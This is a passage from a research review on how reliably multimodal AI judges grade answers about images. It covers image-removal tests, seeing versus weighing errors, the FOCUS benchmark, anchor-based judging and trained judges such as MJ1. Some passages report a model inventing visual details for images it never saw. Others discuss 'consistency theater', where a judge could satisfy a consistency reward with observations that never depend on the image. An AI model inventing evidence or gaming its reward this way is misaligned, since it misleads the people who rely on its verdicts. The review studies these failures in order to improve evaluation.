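A low score is ambiguous, because the judge may have read the original image correctly and missed the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore add a second test on the unedited image, in which the judge must score the correct reasoning higher than the version with the false claim. A judge that can't see the image should succeed at most half the time if the two texts are equally plausible. GPT-4o succeeded 65% of the time on average and Gemini-3.5-Flash 87%.

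The two tests can give very different results. On 22 questions about maps, Llama-3.2-Vision chose the correct reasoning every time, but its verdict grounding score was 0. Its ratings changed after the edit, but rarely by enough to switch its verdict between accept and reject. Some text-only judges reached 64% on these questions, so the wording may have leaked a little information, though not enough to explain a perfect result.

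Differences in the test material help reconcile GPT-4o's 65% with its one-point gain on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Khanbayov and Kurban's two texts differ in a single visual claim, so the judge has little to go on except the image. Ordinary answer pairs also differ in detail, tone and length, and a judge can base its verdict on those differences instead of the image.

The same study casts doubt on tests that only remove the image. Its four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when it came from another question. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 90% and 33%. These judges may be reacting more to the absence of an image than to the loss of its content. Four open models changed more of their verdicts for a wrong image (41%) than for a blank one (24%).

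Cai and colleagues found that judges were generally worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the image was blank. They tested 11 judges with no explanation and with three kinds of explanation, and d′, which measures this ability, was lower with a blank image in 40 of the 44 combinations. Evidently, judges can be swayed by an explanation and still get useful information from the image.

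For the strongest recent models, the available image-removal tests mostly measure how well a model answers questions rather than how well it judges answers. *The Cost of Language* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct option on 93.7% of 79 multiple-choice questions with the image and 48.1% without it. This gap is only a rough estimate of the image's effect, because the researchers had selected the questions from another experiment and the two runs used different settings.

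*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 522 visual reasoning tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four on all three. When one question mentioned rescue workers clearing a muddy channel, the model guessed that a flash flood or debris flow was responsible and described exposed roots and broken logs, which happened to match the missing image.

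An answer that invents evidence about an image is hard for a judge to assess from the text alone, because the invented evidence reads like observation. There seem to be no published results on how much GPT-6 Astra's verdicts change when it chooses between two such answers without the image.

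## Whether judges fail at seeing or at weighing what they see

A judge that accepts an invented inscription on a park bench may have misread the photograph, which is a seeing error, or read it correctly and still preferred the answer that named the park, which is a weighing error. Both errors produce the same verdict but need different remedies. A describer with better vision can correct a seeing error by writing that the bench has no inscription. That description helps much less if the judge had already seen that the bench was blank and didn't act on it. Such a judge needs a different procedure or different training.

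### The 2024 case for seeing errors

Li and colleagues argued that judges mostly fail at basic perception. They sorted 895 of the general and hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench by type of mistake. In 531 pairs the mistake concerned whether an object was present, and in 184 it concerned recognition, such as reading text or locating an object. The rest involved visual attributes (69), counting (60) or other mistakes (51). They treated all 318 reasoning pairs as one further type.

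GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong answer on 67.9% of the object-existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B did so on 80.9% of the recognition pairs. On reasoning pairs, the average error rate and GPT-4o-mini's error rate were both 41.8%.

The comparison is still unfair, because Li and colleagues kept only existence pairs that had misled four small judges, which raises the error rate, and did not filter the reasoning pairs this way. If they had filtered only the reasoning pairs instead, those might well have had the higher error rate. Even with the existing filter, Gemini-1.5-Pro made errors on more of the reasoning pairs (35.8%) than the hallucination pairs (27.5%).

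The filter also makes the finding about model size harder to interpret. Moving from the 7-billion to the 72-billion version of Qwen2-VL cut counting errors from 74.1% to 55.9%, while larger models reduced reasoning errors by only 6.0 points on average. But the 7-billion version was one of the four judges used for filtering, so the filtering itself made its error rate on the counting pairs high.

A more basic problem is that the labels describe what is wrong with an answer, not why the judge accepted it. If one answer mentions a towel that isn't in the picture, the judge may choose it because the judge wrongly sees a towel or because the answer is more detailed. GPT-4o-mini's 67.9% error rate is well above that of guessing, so something steered it towards the wrong answer, perhaps the wording or an expectation about what such a scene contains. The reasoning pairs also include seeing errors,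 since Li and colleagues deliberately chose MathVerse questions that depend heavily on the diagram.

Later training results suggest that poor vision wasn't the whole problem. Skywork-VL Reward uses the same visual encoder as its starting model but was nearly twice as accurate on the hallucination pairs. The encoder was therefore already supplying much of the necessary information, unless training merely taught the model to recognize the style of false answers.

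*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) has a fairer design for comparing types of mistake, because it adds both types to similar material. It starts from easy questions that several models answer correctly, then inserts either a visual misreading or a logical fallacy into a sound chain of reasoning. The final answer stays correct, and the judge has to prefer the chain without the mistake. To learn why a judge missed a mistake, though, a researcher also has to find out what the judge saw.

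### Asking the judge what it sees

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The researchers took correct answers to questions from MLLM-as-a-Judge and altered visual details such as a color, a count or a position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. They counted an error whenever the judge scored the altered answer equal to or higher than the correct one.

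They also asked the judge a separate question about the image. For each misjudged pair, they classed the failure as a seeing error if the judge also got this question wrong, and as a weighing error if the judge answered it correctly.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Seeing errors | Weighing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
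| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The third judge is the one Park and colleagues trained. The other two made more errors in weighing what they saw than in reading the image, which limits the gain from better vision. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misread the image in at least 14.0% of cases and so read it correctly in at most 86.0%. It made weighing errors in at least 19.1% of the cases it read correctly. If it read every image correctly but still made weighing errors at the same rate, it would be wrong at least 19.1% of the time, compared with 30.5% now. Flex-Judge's error rate would fall from 23.5% to 15.6% at best.

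Park and colleagues also made versions with both faulty reasoning and false visual details. The untrained judges rejected these more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy was over 10 points lower when only the visual details were false. A judge can reject an answer for bad reasoning without looking at the image.

The split between seeing and weighing errors is less certain than the totals, because it depends on one question per case. A judge that can't see the detail may guess the answer correctly, and its error is then counted as a weighing error. If the question has four equally likely answers, a quarter of guesses would be right, so the 14.0% of recorded seeing errors would imply a true rate of about 18.7%, leaving 11.7% for weighing. With two possible answers, the figures would be 28.0% and 2.4%, and nearly all the errors would be seeing errors.

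The question also directs the judge to a particular detail, whereas a judge scoring an answer has to work out for itself which of a dozen claims needs checking. A judge may be able to count the chairs when asked but never count them while grading, which is neither poor vision nor quite a failure to weigh evidence. And if the altered answer contains two false details, a correct reply about one doesn't show whether the judge can see that the other is false.

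The seeing category may measure more than how well a model reads images. Flex-Judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on text-only examples of judging, which is very unlikely to have improved its vision. Yet in the table, its seeing errors fell by 4.6 points and its weighing errors by only 2.3. A case counts as a seeing error only if the verdict is also wrong, so better judging can reduce seeing errors even when the model reads images no better.

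### Evidence from models that answer questions

Studies of models that answer questions, rather than judge answers, have tested the same distinction more strictly. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) uses a series of probes about the visual evidence instead of a single question. All five models it tested were less accurate when the wording strongly favored a particular answer, even when they had passed every probe. Rewording the text to favor that answer less could change a model's decision without changing its answers to the probes.

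*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examines the models' internal states. When a model calls a blue banana "yellow", its internal state encodes "blue" almost as strongly as when it answers correctly. The ratio of the two strengths was between 0.81 and 1.20 in all ten models. Over 3,451 cases, the strength of the encoding predicted correct answers barely better than chance (0.528, where 0.5 is chance). This is good evidence that the models err in weighing what they see, but it comes from a case where the color is easy to see and the expected answer is unusually strong.

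The balance between seeing and weighing errors shifts with harder visual material. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* classifies 8,573 failed first attempts at visual reasoning tasks and attributes 53% of them to misreading visible properties such as scale, direction and alignment, 41% to wrong inferences about things the image doesn't show, and only 5% to faulty logic. Even for one model, the ratio of seeing to weighing errors probably varies with how hard the deciding detail is to see and how attractive the wrong answer is.

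Khanbayov and Kurban tested judges on image edits and found that, on their two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only 54% of the edits that concerned a detail it could otherwise read. Their score can't separate edits the judge missed from edits it saw but gave less weight than the text, so the 54% isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Training a judge to act on the image

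Park and colleagues trained their judge on about 3,000 sets of three answers. Each set starts with an answer that matches the known solution. A strong vision-language model lists three to six visual details that matter to the question and don't appear in its text. The model then writes two false versions of the answer in the same format, one with altered details and one that also has faulty reasoning. The researchers discard a version if its final answer is still correct.

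The judge has to rank the correct answer first, the visually false one second and the doubly false one last. Its reward is:

reward = format × ranking

The format term is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The ranking term is 1 for the right order, 2/3 if two neighboring answers are swapped, 1/3 if the order is further off, and 0 if it is fully reversed. For each set, the judge writes five verdicts, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the five rewards are 1, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the average is 0.53, so training makes the first three verdicts more likely.

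A weakness of this reward is that a judge gets 2/3 whether it confuses the two false answers, which matters little, or ranks the visually false answer above the correct one, which is the fault the training should remove. In the example above, training could reinforce that fault.

Starting from Flex-Judge, the method still cut total errors on altered answers from 23.5% to 14.3%. Weighing errors fell by almost half and seeing errors by a little over a quarter, although the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Since the training and test answers contain the same sort of alteration, the judge may partly have learned how altered answers tend to read.

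The gain on ordinary answers was much smaller. Across all of MLLM-as-a-Judge, accuracy on pairs without ties rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training examples per version, ordinary preference pairs alone raised accuracy to 64.1%. Switching to the altered answers brought it to 64.4%, and the ranking reward to 64.8%. Most of the improvement on pairs therefore came from additional training in judging rather than from the special data. The ranking reward had a clearer effect when the judge ordered several answers, reducing the edit distance from 0.513 to 0.500.

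Changing the procedure can also reduce weighing errors, without any training. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) examines models that see several possible answers but still commit to one, for example when asked about "the cup" in a picture of two cups. Models that had correctly listed the candidates still committed to one more than 95% of the time. A prompt that required them to apply the evidence step by step before answering cut the rate below 13%. However, the same kind of prompt left some models unchanged or made them worse, and a generic version didn't reliably beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

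### FOCUS and the 2026 judges

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested newer judges on altered answers. Their benchmark, FOCUS, has 4,089 altered outputs. 1,726 are text answers about images, and the rest are generated images. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the original text answers and the alterations. Human reviewers decided that 1,253 of the altered texts deserved a lower score and that the other 473, which included paraphrases, did not.

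The judges worked in three ways. In single scoring, the judge scores each answer alone, and it fails if the altered answer gets the same score as the original. In pair comparison, it fails unless it chooses the original as the only winner. In reference-guided scoring, it receives the original as a model answer, and it fails if it gives the altered one full marks. Some prompts added a rubric or rules, and some asked for separate verdicts on criteria such as visual grounding and completeness. The table gives failure rates for text answers as percentages.

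| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, basic prompt | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Single, rubric | 36.6 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Single, criteria | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Single, criteria and rubric | 27.9 | 26.4 | 24.6 | 37.6 |
| Pair, basic prompt | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Pair, rules | 13.3 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 13.6 |
| Pair, criteria | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
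| Pair, criteria and rules | 11.9 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 14.7 |
| Reference-guided | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |

Pair comparison looks much more reliable than single scoring. One likely reason is that the difference between two nearly identical answers shows the judge what to check. In one example, the original answer lists strawberries on a table and the altered one lists raspberries, so the judge only has to look at the berries. This works like the separate question in Park and colleagues' test, and it suggests that many failures in single scoring come from not checking a detail that the judge could see. Real answers to the same question usually differ in many places, so comparing them is less helpful for finding what to check.

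Judges also often changed their scores after harmless changes to an answer, which casts doubt on the single-scoring figures. With the basic prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its score the same after 32.3% of the real errors and 43.4% of the harmless changes. When GPT-5.4 scored separate criteria, the figures were 28.2% and 28.4%, so its scores changed about as often for a harmless change as for an error. A judge that gives several scores has more chances to change one of them, and the measure counts any change as a success. Better detection may therefore explain little of the lower failure rates with criteria. Pair comparison had a related problem, since the judges rarely called two equally good answers equal.

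Khan and colleagues sort the errors into four types: 500 in visual grounding, 388 in visual reasoning, 187 in long-form writing and 178 in semantic interpretation, which covers context and cultural meaning. In single scoring, judges missed grounding and semantic errors most often. They missed substantially fewer of both in pair comparison.

These types don't correspond neatly to seeing and weighing. One "reasoning" error changes a target on a billboard from 25% to 20%, and the arithmetic that follows is correct, so the judge has to catch a misread number. Of the grounding alterations, 131 only make a detail vaguer or omit it, such as by writing "vehicle" for "Tesla". A judge that leaves the score unchanged in these cases may have seen everything and decided that the answer was still good enough.

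The judges' written explanations give more direct evidence of weighing errors. Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the Gemini judge's explanations and look for any mention of a mistake. In some cases the judge had named an error but left the score unchanged, more often in single scoring than in pair comparison. They write in their conclusion that this happens often, but in their analysis, counting these cases as detections improves the results only marginally. So in most failures the judge never mentioned the error, perhaps because it didn't see the error, didn't check for it, or judged it not worth reporting.

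Judges' explanations are an imperfect guide to their mistakes. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, uses an automatic classifier to infer a verdict from each explanation. When the judges were wrong, the inferred verdict matched their actual verdict 65.8% of the time. The match rate was 82.7% for explanations and labels written by people, so some of the mismatches are probably the classifier's mistakes. Most explanations of wrong verdicts support those verdicts, so a developer can't count on finding the right reading in them.

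More reasoning does not reliably improve judging. In FOCUS, a higher reasoning setting improved single scores for text answers but generally worsened pair comparisons.

### What a description could mend

A description can make up for a judge's error in seeing if it accurately includes the detail that decides the answer. In another FOCUS example, a cupcake has rainbow sprinkles, but in the altered answer they are chocolate. A description that mentions rainbow sprinkles would help a judge with poor vision, though a generic caption might mention only the cupcake.

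Descriptions may also help when the judge could see a detail but didn't check it or couldn't use it while reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, answered questions about position far better from its own descriptions than from the images. Under Park and colleagues' test, some such failures would count as weighing errors, so the share of errors that descriptions could fix may be larger than the share classed as seeing errors.

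A text-only judge would share the errors that judges make even when they have the correct fact in writing. Reference-guided scoring in FOCUS comes close to testing for these errors. The judge has the original answer as well as the image, so it can find the false claim by comparing two texts. The four judges still gave full marks to between 15.1% and 21.8% of the altered answers. Some of those marks may be fair, because 174 of the 1,253 alterations (13.9%) mainly remove or blur detail. These alterations could account for most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures, but they leave more of Qwen3.5's unexplained.

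An ordinary description would probably help less than these references, which match the altered answers almost word for word. When Khan and colleagues substituted a differently worded reference, failures rose from 15.1% to 18.8% for Gemini and from 21.8% to 23.1% for Qwen3.5. A text judge can also prefer richer answers, as a judge that views the image does, and a description does not remove that preference.

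A judge can catch some errors without seeing the image. One altered answer in FOCUS describes office workers leaning forward to take notes and cites this as a sign that they want to keep their distance. A capable text judge can reject that reasoning without a description of the image, and a good description may not stop a weak judge from accepting it.

Adding a selection step before the judge also creates errors. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests judges on very long videos, using a retriever to pick the clips the judge will see. The researchers inspected 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61%, the retriever missed the deciding evidence, and in another 15% it found the right clip but the sampled frames missed the moment. The judge misread a visible detail in about 6% of the pairs and reasoned badly from the evidence in about 16%. A describer makes the same kind of selection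 when it decides what to write down, although an image is much easier to cover than a day of video.

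## Whether a description plus the image beats either alone

A judge can describe an image in writing and then decide with both the description and the image available. The description may put a visual fact into a form the judge can use, and the judge can look at the image for anything the description leaves out. Kumar et al. and Zou et al. both built judges that work this way.

The description adds no information, because the judge already has the image it was written from. Any gain has to come from making the information in the image easier to use.

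There are decent reasons to expect a judge to do better with both a description and the image than with either alone. Some models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, handle certain visual facts better when they are put into words. Kumar and colleagues also point to studies in which models attended less to the image the longer they wrote. A verdict usually comes at the end of a long analysis, when that attention is lowest, so it could help to have observations written at the start. Once a judge has written "there is no inscription on the bench", it would also have to contradict its own text to praise an answer that quotes one.

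Because of the same tendency to stay consistent, a judge that misreads the bench will write down the misreading and then rely on it. So the method should help mostly with errors in how the judge weighs what it sees.

### An early attempt to make judges look first

The first test went badly. Chen and colleagues normally had GPT-4V and Gemini analyse the answers and then give a verdict. In a second version, they added three steps before the analysis, covering the image and instruction together, the image alone, and the instruction alone. The judge thus interpreted the image and responded to the instruction itself before it assessed the answers.

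The averages below cover only datasets with results for both versions, so a few differ slightly from the published averages. Each cell gives the normal result first, then the result with the extra steps.

| Measure | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring (correlation with people) | 0.557 → 0.299 | 0.332 → 0.147 |
| Pairs with ties (accuracy) | 0.683 → 0.563 | 0.609 → 0.276 |
| Pairs without ties (accuracy) | 0.806 → 0.728 | 0.723 → 0.356 |
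| Ranking (edit distance, lower is better) | 0.351 → 0.419 | 0.400 → 0.505 |

Both judges got worse on every measure. GPT-4V's correlation with human scores fell on all ten datasets, and on one it dropped from 0.431 to 0.038.

On a set of difficult cases, Chen and colleagues report that hallucinations in the judges' analyses fell by 28% to 49%, depending on the task and the step. All of these percentages are multiples of 1/39, so they probably come from only 39 cases. Some cases were also picked because they contained hallucinations, and some of those hallucinations would likely have disappeared on a second run anyway.

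It seems odd that a judge could hallucinate less and judge worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge's reading and answer interfere with its verdict, especially if they contain a mistake. A judge might make fewer mistakes overall but rely more heavily on those that remain. That can't fully explain Gemini's result, though, because its accuracy on pairs without ties ended up well below chance. Gemini may have had trouble following the longer procedure. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones handle long instructions much better, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen today.

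### Captions, own answers and anchors

Zou and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, testing eight judges on the same pairs in four ways. In the base version, the judge receives the image, the question and the two answers. In the other three, it also receives a text the same model wrote beforehand: a generic caption, its own answer to the question, or an anchor made by correcting the two answers.

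The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the base judge, in percentage points. The first three columns of numbers are for MLLM-as-a-Judge (7,756 pairs) and the last three are for VL-RewardBench (1,247 pairs).

| Judge | Caption | Own answer | Anchor | Caption | Own answer | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.66 | −1.31 | +9.33 | −1.76 | −0.70 | +5.83 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −0.02 | +1.42 | +6.45 | +0.40 | +1.59 | +4.83 |
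| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +0.41 | +1.58 | +5.74 | −0.22 | +1.66 | +3.94 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | +1.45 | −2.10 | +9.84 | +0.48 | −0.25 | +5.06 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | +0.32 | +0.86 | +5.82 | +1.06 | +1.94 | +4.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | −1.52 | −2.93 | +3.27 | +1.48 | +1.83 | +2.56 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −0.07 | −0.93 | +2.59 | +0.46 | +1.36 | +3.20 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | −0.12 | −0.08 | +3.92 | −0.23 | +0.73 | +2.73 |
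| **Average** | **−0.03** | **−0.44** | **+5.87** | **+0.21** | **+1.02** | **+4.02** |

The anchor helped in all sixteen tests. A generic caption helped in eight and hurt in eight, and made almost no difference on average. The judge's own answer helped in nine and hurt in seven, with a small average loss on one benchmark and a small average gain on the other.

If adding text changes about a fifth of a judge's verdicts, the standard error of the change in accuracy is around 0.5 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1.3 on VL-RewardBench. Most of the changes from captions are no larger than that. The anchor's gains on MLLM-as-a-Judge are much larger. Some of its smaller gains on VL-RewardBench could be due to chance if taken individually, but chance is unlikely to explain why all eight judges improve.

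Each judge in these tests wrote its own caption, so the caption couldn't make up for poor vision. A careful caption from a person or a stronger model could help more, particularly for the weaker judges. But at least for these eight models, describing the image before judging did not by itself make a judge better.

### How an anchor changes the verdict

One question in MLLM-as-a-Judge is about the make of the car on the left of a photograph. Answer A is a single sentence that identifies the car as a Volkswagen from its logo. Answer B also identifies it as a Volkswagen and mentions the grille. It adds some background on the company, notes that the model isn't identifiable, and infers from the charging cable that the car is electric or hybrid. People preferred Answer B.

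When Gemini-2.5-Flash used its own answer as a reference, it wrote only that the car was a Volkswagen, as shown by the logo. It then chose Answer A, on the grounds that the image didn't support the claim about an electric or hybrid car. The image showed the cable, but the reference didn't mention it.

With BIRCH, the same judge goes through the following steps:

1. **Correct.** It revises each answer against the image and leaves sound statements alone.
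2. **Merge.** The resulting anchor states that the car is a Volkswagen, that a cable connects it to a charging station, that it is therefore likely to be electric or hybrid, and that its exact model is unclear. The company background has gone, and a flat claim about the type of car has become a likely one.
3. **Compare.** Next to the anchor, the detail about the cable counts in favour of Answer B, which the judge selects.

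The first two steps happen in one pass and the comparison in a second. The judge still has the image during the comparison, so BIRCH is a native judge with a description. The comparison prompt describes the anchor as "a reliable and accurate reference answer".

The example shows why the describer needs to see the candidate answers. A judge with a short reference can't distinguish a detail that the image contradicts from one that the reference omits, and it tends to treat both as unsupported. A generic caption often leads to the opposite mistake, as with the park bench. An anchor addresses every claim in either answer, so in principle the judge doesn't have to guess.

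GPT-4o's results on MLLM-as-a-Judge fit this account. The table separates pairs where people preferred the richer answer (about 68%) from those where they preferred the plainer one.

| GPT-4o with | Richer answer is right | Plainer answer is right | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 85.3% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Image and own answer | 80.7% | 31.8% | 65.1% |
| Image and anchor | 90.1% | 45.3% | 75.8% |

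GPT-4o's own answer made it less likely to favour rich answers, whether or not they were right. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points on the pairs in which the plainer answer was right, but fell by 4.6 points on the larger group, in which the richer answer was right, so overall accuracy fell. If the groups had been the same size, the same changes would have raised overall accuracy slightly. The anchor improved accuracy on both groups, and about two-thirds of its overall gain came from pairs in which the plainer answer was right.

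Even so, when the plainer answer was the right choice, GPT-4o with an anchor picked it less than half the time. Zou and colleagues give this breakdown for five judges, and only Gemini-2.5-Flash (52.0%) and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B (50.7%) got above 50%. One possible reason is that the anchor merges the two answers. The richer answer supplies more of the anchor's text, so it will usually resemble the anchor more closely, even when it contains an error.

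### When a candidate's mistake gets into the anchor

Showing the describer the answers also exposes it to their errors. In one example, the question is how many likes a TikTok user has, according to a bar chart. Answer A gives the correct figure, 5,200 million. Answer B gives 5.2 million and explains at some length where this appears in the chart. GPT-4o copied 5.2 million into the anchor, along with a similar explanation, then judged both answers against the anchor and chose Answer B because it matched.

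A candidate can influence the anchor without such an obvious error. When asked which country a map highlights, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B answered "New Zealand" from the image and question alone. After reading an answer that also named Australia, it wrote in its anchor that both countries were highlighted. People had preferred the answer that mentioned Australia, so the change helped here. But it also shows how easily a judge's account of an image can shift towards a candidate's claims, and the procedure cannot distinguish a useful hint from a false one.

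Some invented numbers give a sense of how much leakage the method can tolerate. Suppose a judge is right 65% of the time without an anchor, 90% when the anchor is correct about the deciding point, and 20% when the anchor is wrong about it. If the anchor is correct in a share c of pairs, wrong in a share w, and makes no difference in the rest, the change in accuracy is:

0.25c − 0.45w

With c = 0.4 and w = 0.1, accuracy rises by 5.5 points. If w rises to 0.22, the gain almost disappears. In this example, a wrong anchor lowers accuracy by nearly twice as much as a correct one raises it, and the instruction to treat the anchor as reliable presumably makes the loss larger.

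The anchors seem to be right more often than the answers they come from. When GPT-5 scored them for correctness, the original answers averaged 3.10 and 3.21, the anchors by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74, and those by Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 4.38. GPT-5 is an automatic judge too, and may score merged text higher partly because it is fuller. The difference between the two models' anchors is more convincing, and fits the weaker judges' smaller gains in the main comparison.

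A reliable anchor doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In one example, the question is what fills an oval object that a boy is holding. One answer is that the object is a balloon with a light gas inside. The other answer is more detailed but leaves out what is inside. The judge chose the more detailed answer even though the anchor was reliable.

### The cost of an anchor and the corrected labels

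An anchor roughly doubles the time a verdict takes. Zou and colleagues timed LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B at 3.87 seconds per pair without one and 7.47 seconds with one. A developer could use the extra time for a second vote instead, but voting seems to help less. In the VL-RewardBench study, using seven votes instead of one raised GPT-4o's macro average by 2.4 points, whereas the anchor added 5.8 points to its accuracy with one extra pass. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different metrics and labels.

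All four methods were scored against the same labels, which Zou and colleagues had corrected, so the anchor's lead can't come from a difference in data. The corrections could still have widened that lead. In each of the four corrections that the paper illustrates, the original label favoured an answer that conflicts with the image, such as one that counts 27 flags in a scene with many more. Fixing such labels rewards any method that checks claims against the image. That is reasonable, but the anchor's lead might have been smaller on the original labels.

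The anchor might also improve the judge's choice because revising and merging two answers makes it analyze them for longer and in more detail, but this explanation is untested. Having the judge correct and merge the answers without the image would show how much of the gain depends on the image. GPT-4o did almost as well on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image, so a text-only anchor might do better than expected.

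### MJ1 and the verification chain

BIRCH needs two passes, while MJ1, the judge that Kumar and colleagues trained, needs only one. MJ1 writes its observations, lists and verifies the claims in each response, and evaluates the responses on criteria such as accuracy and completeness. It then gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The judge writes its observations first, but they aren't quite a generic description because it has already received the question and both responses. It can look for what they mention, but they can also influence what it reports, so a false claim can end up in the observations, just as it can in an anchor. The chain still keeps the observations and the claims in separate sections, where a reader can compare them.

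### How much the chain contributes

Kumar and colleagues first tried the chain as a prompt, without training the model. They tested Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, on 500 samples from each of two subtasks of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Compared with a prompt that let the model reason freely, the chain raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on multimodal reasoning.

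Those gains of 3.8 and 1.7 points amount to about 19 and 8 more correct verdicts in 500. If the two prompts led to different verdicts on a quarter of the samples, the standard error of each gain would be about 2.2 points. The gains would then be 1.7 and 0.8 standard errors from zero, so neither would be clearly distinguishable from chance. On the full benchmark, the same untrained model scored 59.5% on editing and 57.3% on reasoning. Those scores differ from the 500-sample baselines by 2.9 and 3.9 points, as much as the chain appeared to add. The evidence is weakest on reasoning, the subtask most like judging answers about an image.

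Training had a much larger effect. The model first learned to imitate example judgments in the required format, and then went through reinforcement learning. The training data comprised about 70,000 samples, of which 38,000 concerned image editing and 20,000 concerned reasoning. The reward in the second stage was:

reward = format + correctness + consistency

The format term is worth up to 0.2, and the correctness and consistency terms are each 0 or 1. The judge earns the correctness point if it gives the preferred response the higher score. To measure consistency, Kumar and colleagues swap the two responses, along with the judge's observations, claims and verification for each. The judge then writes a new evaluation and new scores, and earns the point if it still prefers the same response.

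The table compares MJ1's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, before and after training, with that of Gemini 3 Pro.

| Subtask | Before training | After training | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from text | 60.0% | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| Image editing | 59.5% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| Text and images in sequence | 57.3% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Multimodal reasoning | 57.3% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| Average | 58.5% | 77.0% | 76.3% |

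That is an impressive score for a small model, but the model's 0.7-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is about the size of the sampling error, and it was 3.1 points behind on reasoning.

The experiments don't show how much of the 18.5-point gain is due to the chain, because Kumar and colleagues did not train a second judge on the same data and rewards with free-form reasoning. The prompting test suggests a small direct effect, but the chain could matter more in training than as a prompt, because it gives the model a consistent structure to improve. However, judges such as R1-Reward also made large gains on VL-RewardBench after training that didn't require a separate list of observations.

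Some of the improvement may come from reduced position bias rather than better use of the image. Before Kumar and colleagues added the consistency reward, the model chose the first response about twice as often as the second, although the labels were balanced. If it chose the first response regardless of content on a third of the pairs and judged the others on their content, it would score 50% on that third, so its overall accuracy of 58.5% implies about 63% on the rest. Judging every pair that accurately would raise overall accuracy by roughly four points.

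None of the reward terms checks the observations against the image. A judge could write plausible observations that don't depend on the image, reach a verdict from them, and reverse it correctly when the responses change places. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call "consistency theater", but argue that it would be difficult because the judge has to commit to its observations first. They expect such a judge to lose points for correctness on pairs that only the image can settle. That argument holds only if the training data contains enough of those pairs. The experiments on reward models trained on collections such as POVID showed that a model can identify most of the preferred answers from the wording alone.

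### Real, swapped and blank images

To test whether the chain depends on the images, Kumar and colleagues ran the untrained model with the structured prompt and either the correct images, images from other samples, or a blank grey square. They measured accuracy and how often the model's preference reversed correctly when the responses swapped positions.

Accuracy was highest with the real images and close to chance with wrong or blank ones. Consistency was also highest with the real images, but it was lower with wrong images than with blank ones. The paper's explanation is that a model given a blank square invents observations that may happen to suit the responses, while a model given the wrong picture describes it accurately, and that description conflicts with the claims. This suggests that the untrained model was responding to what the images showed, because a judge that only registered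 whether an image was present should not have done worse with a wrong one.

The fall in accuracy is much less informative than it looks, because in image editing the responses being judged are themselves pictures. If grey squares replace them, any judge would have almost nothing to compare and would drop to chance. When the two answers are text, as with a question about a park bench, the judge can still read them without the photograph, and GPT-4o lost only one to three points on such pairs when the image was removed. Results for the reasoning subtask alone would be a fairer test, although some of its answers also include images.

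Running the same test with the free-form prompt would also help, because without it we can't tell whether the chain made the model rely more on the images. Developers would use the trained version of MJ1, whose dependence on images remains unmeasured. Khanbayov and Kurban list it among the judges they have not yet audited with edited images. They also have not yet tested a judge that is explicitly told to look before it scores, which would test the main idea behind the chain more directly.

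### Judges that go back to the image

If the judge failed to make out a detail, its own description can't recover it, but cropping and enlarging part of the image sometimes can, because vision-language models often process large images at reduced resolution. Several recent systems therefore let the judge collect more visual evidence before it decides.

In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use tools. It can zoom in on a region, retrieve pages from a long document, or run one of 19 checks on the text of an answer, such as a word count. It alternates between reasoning and tool use until it gives a verdict. In one example, two answers give different zip codes for mailing a complaint form. The untrained model found an address in Las Vegas and accepted 89104. The trained judge searched the document for the zip code, found the mailing address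 in Carson City on page 5, and correctly chose 89706.

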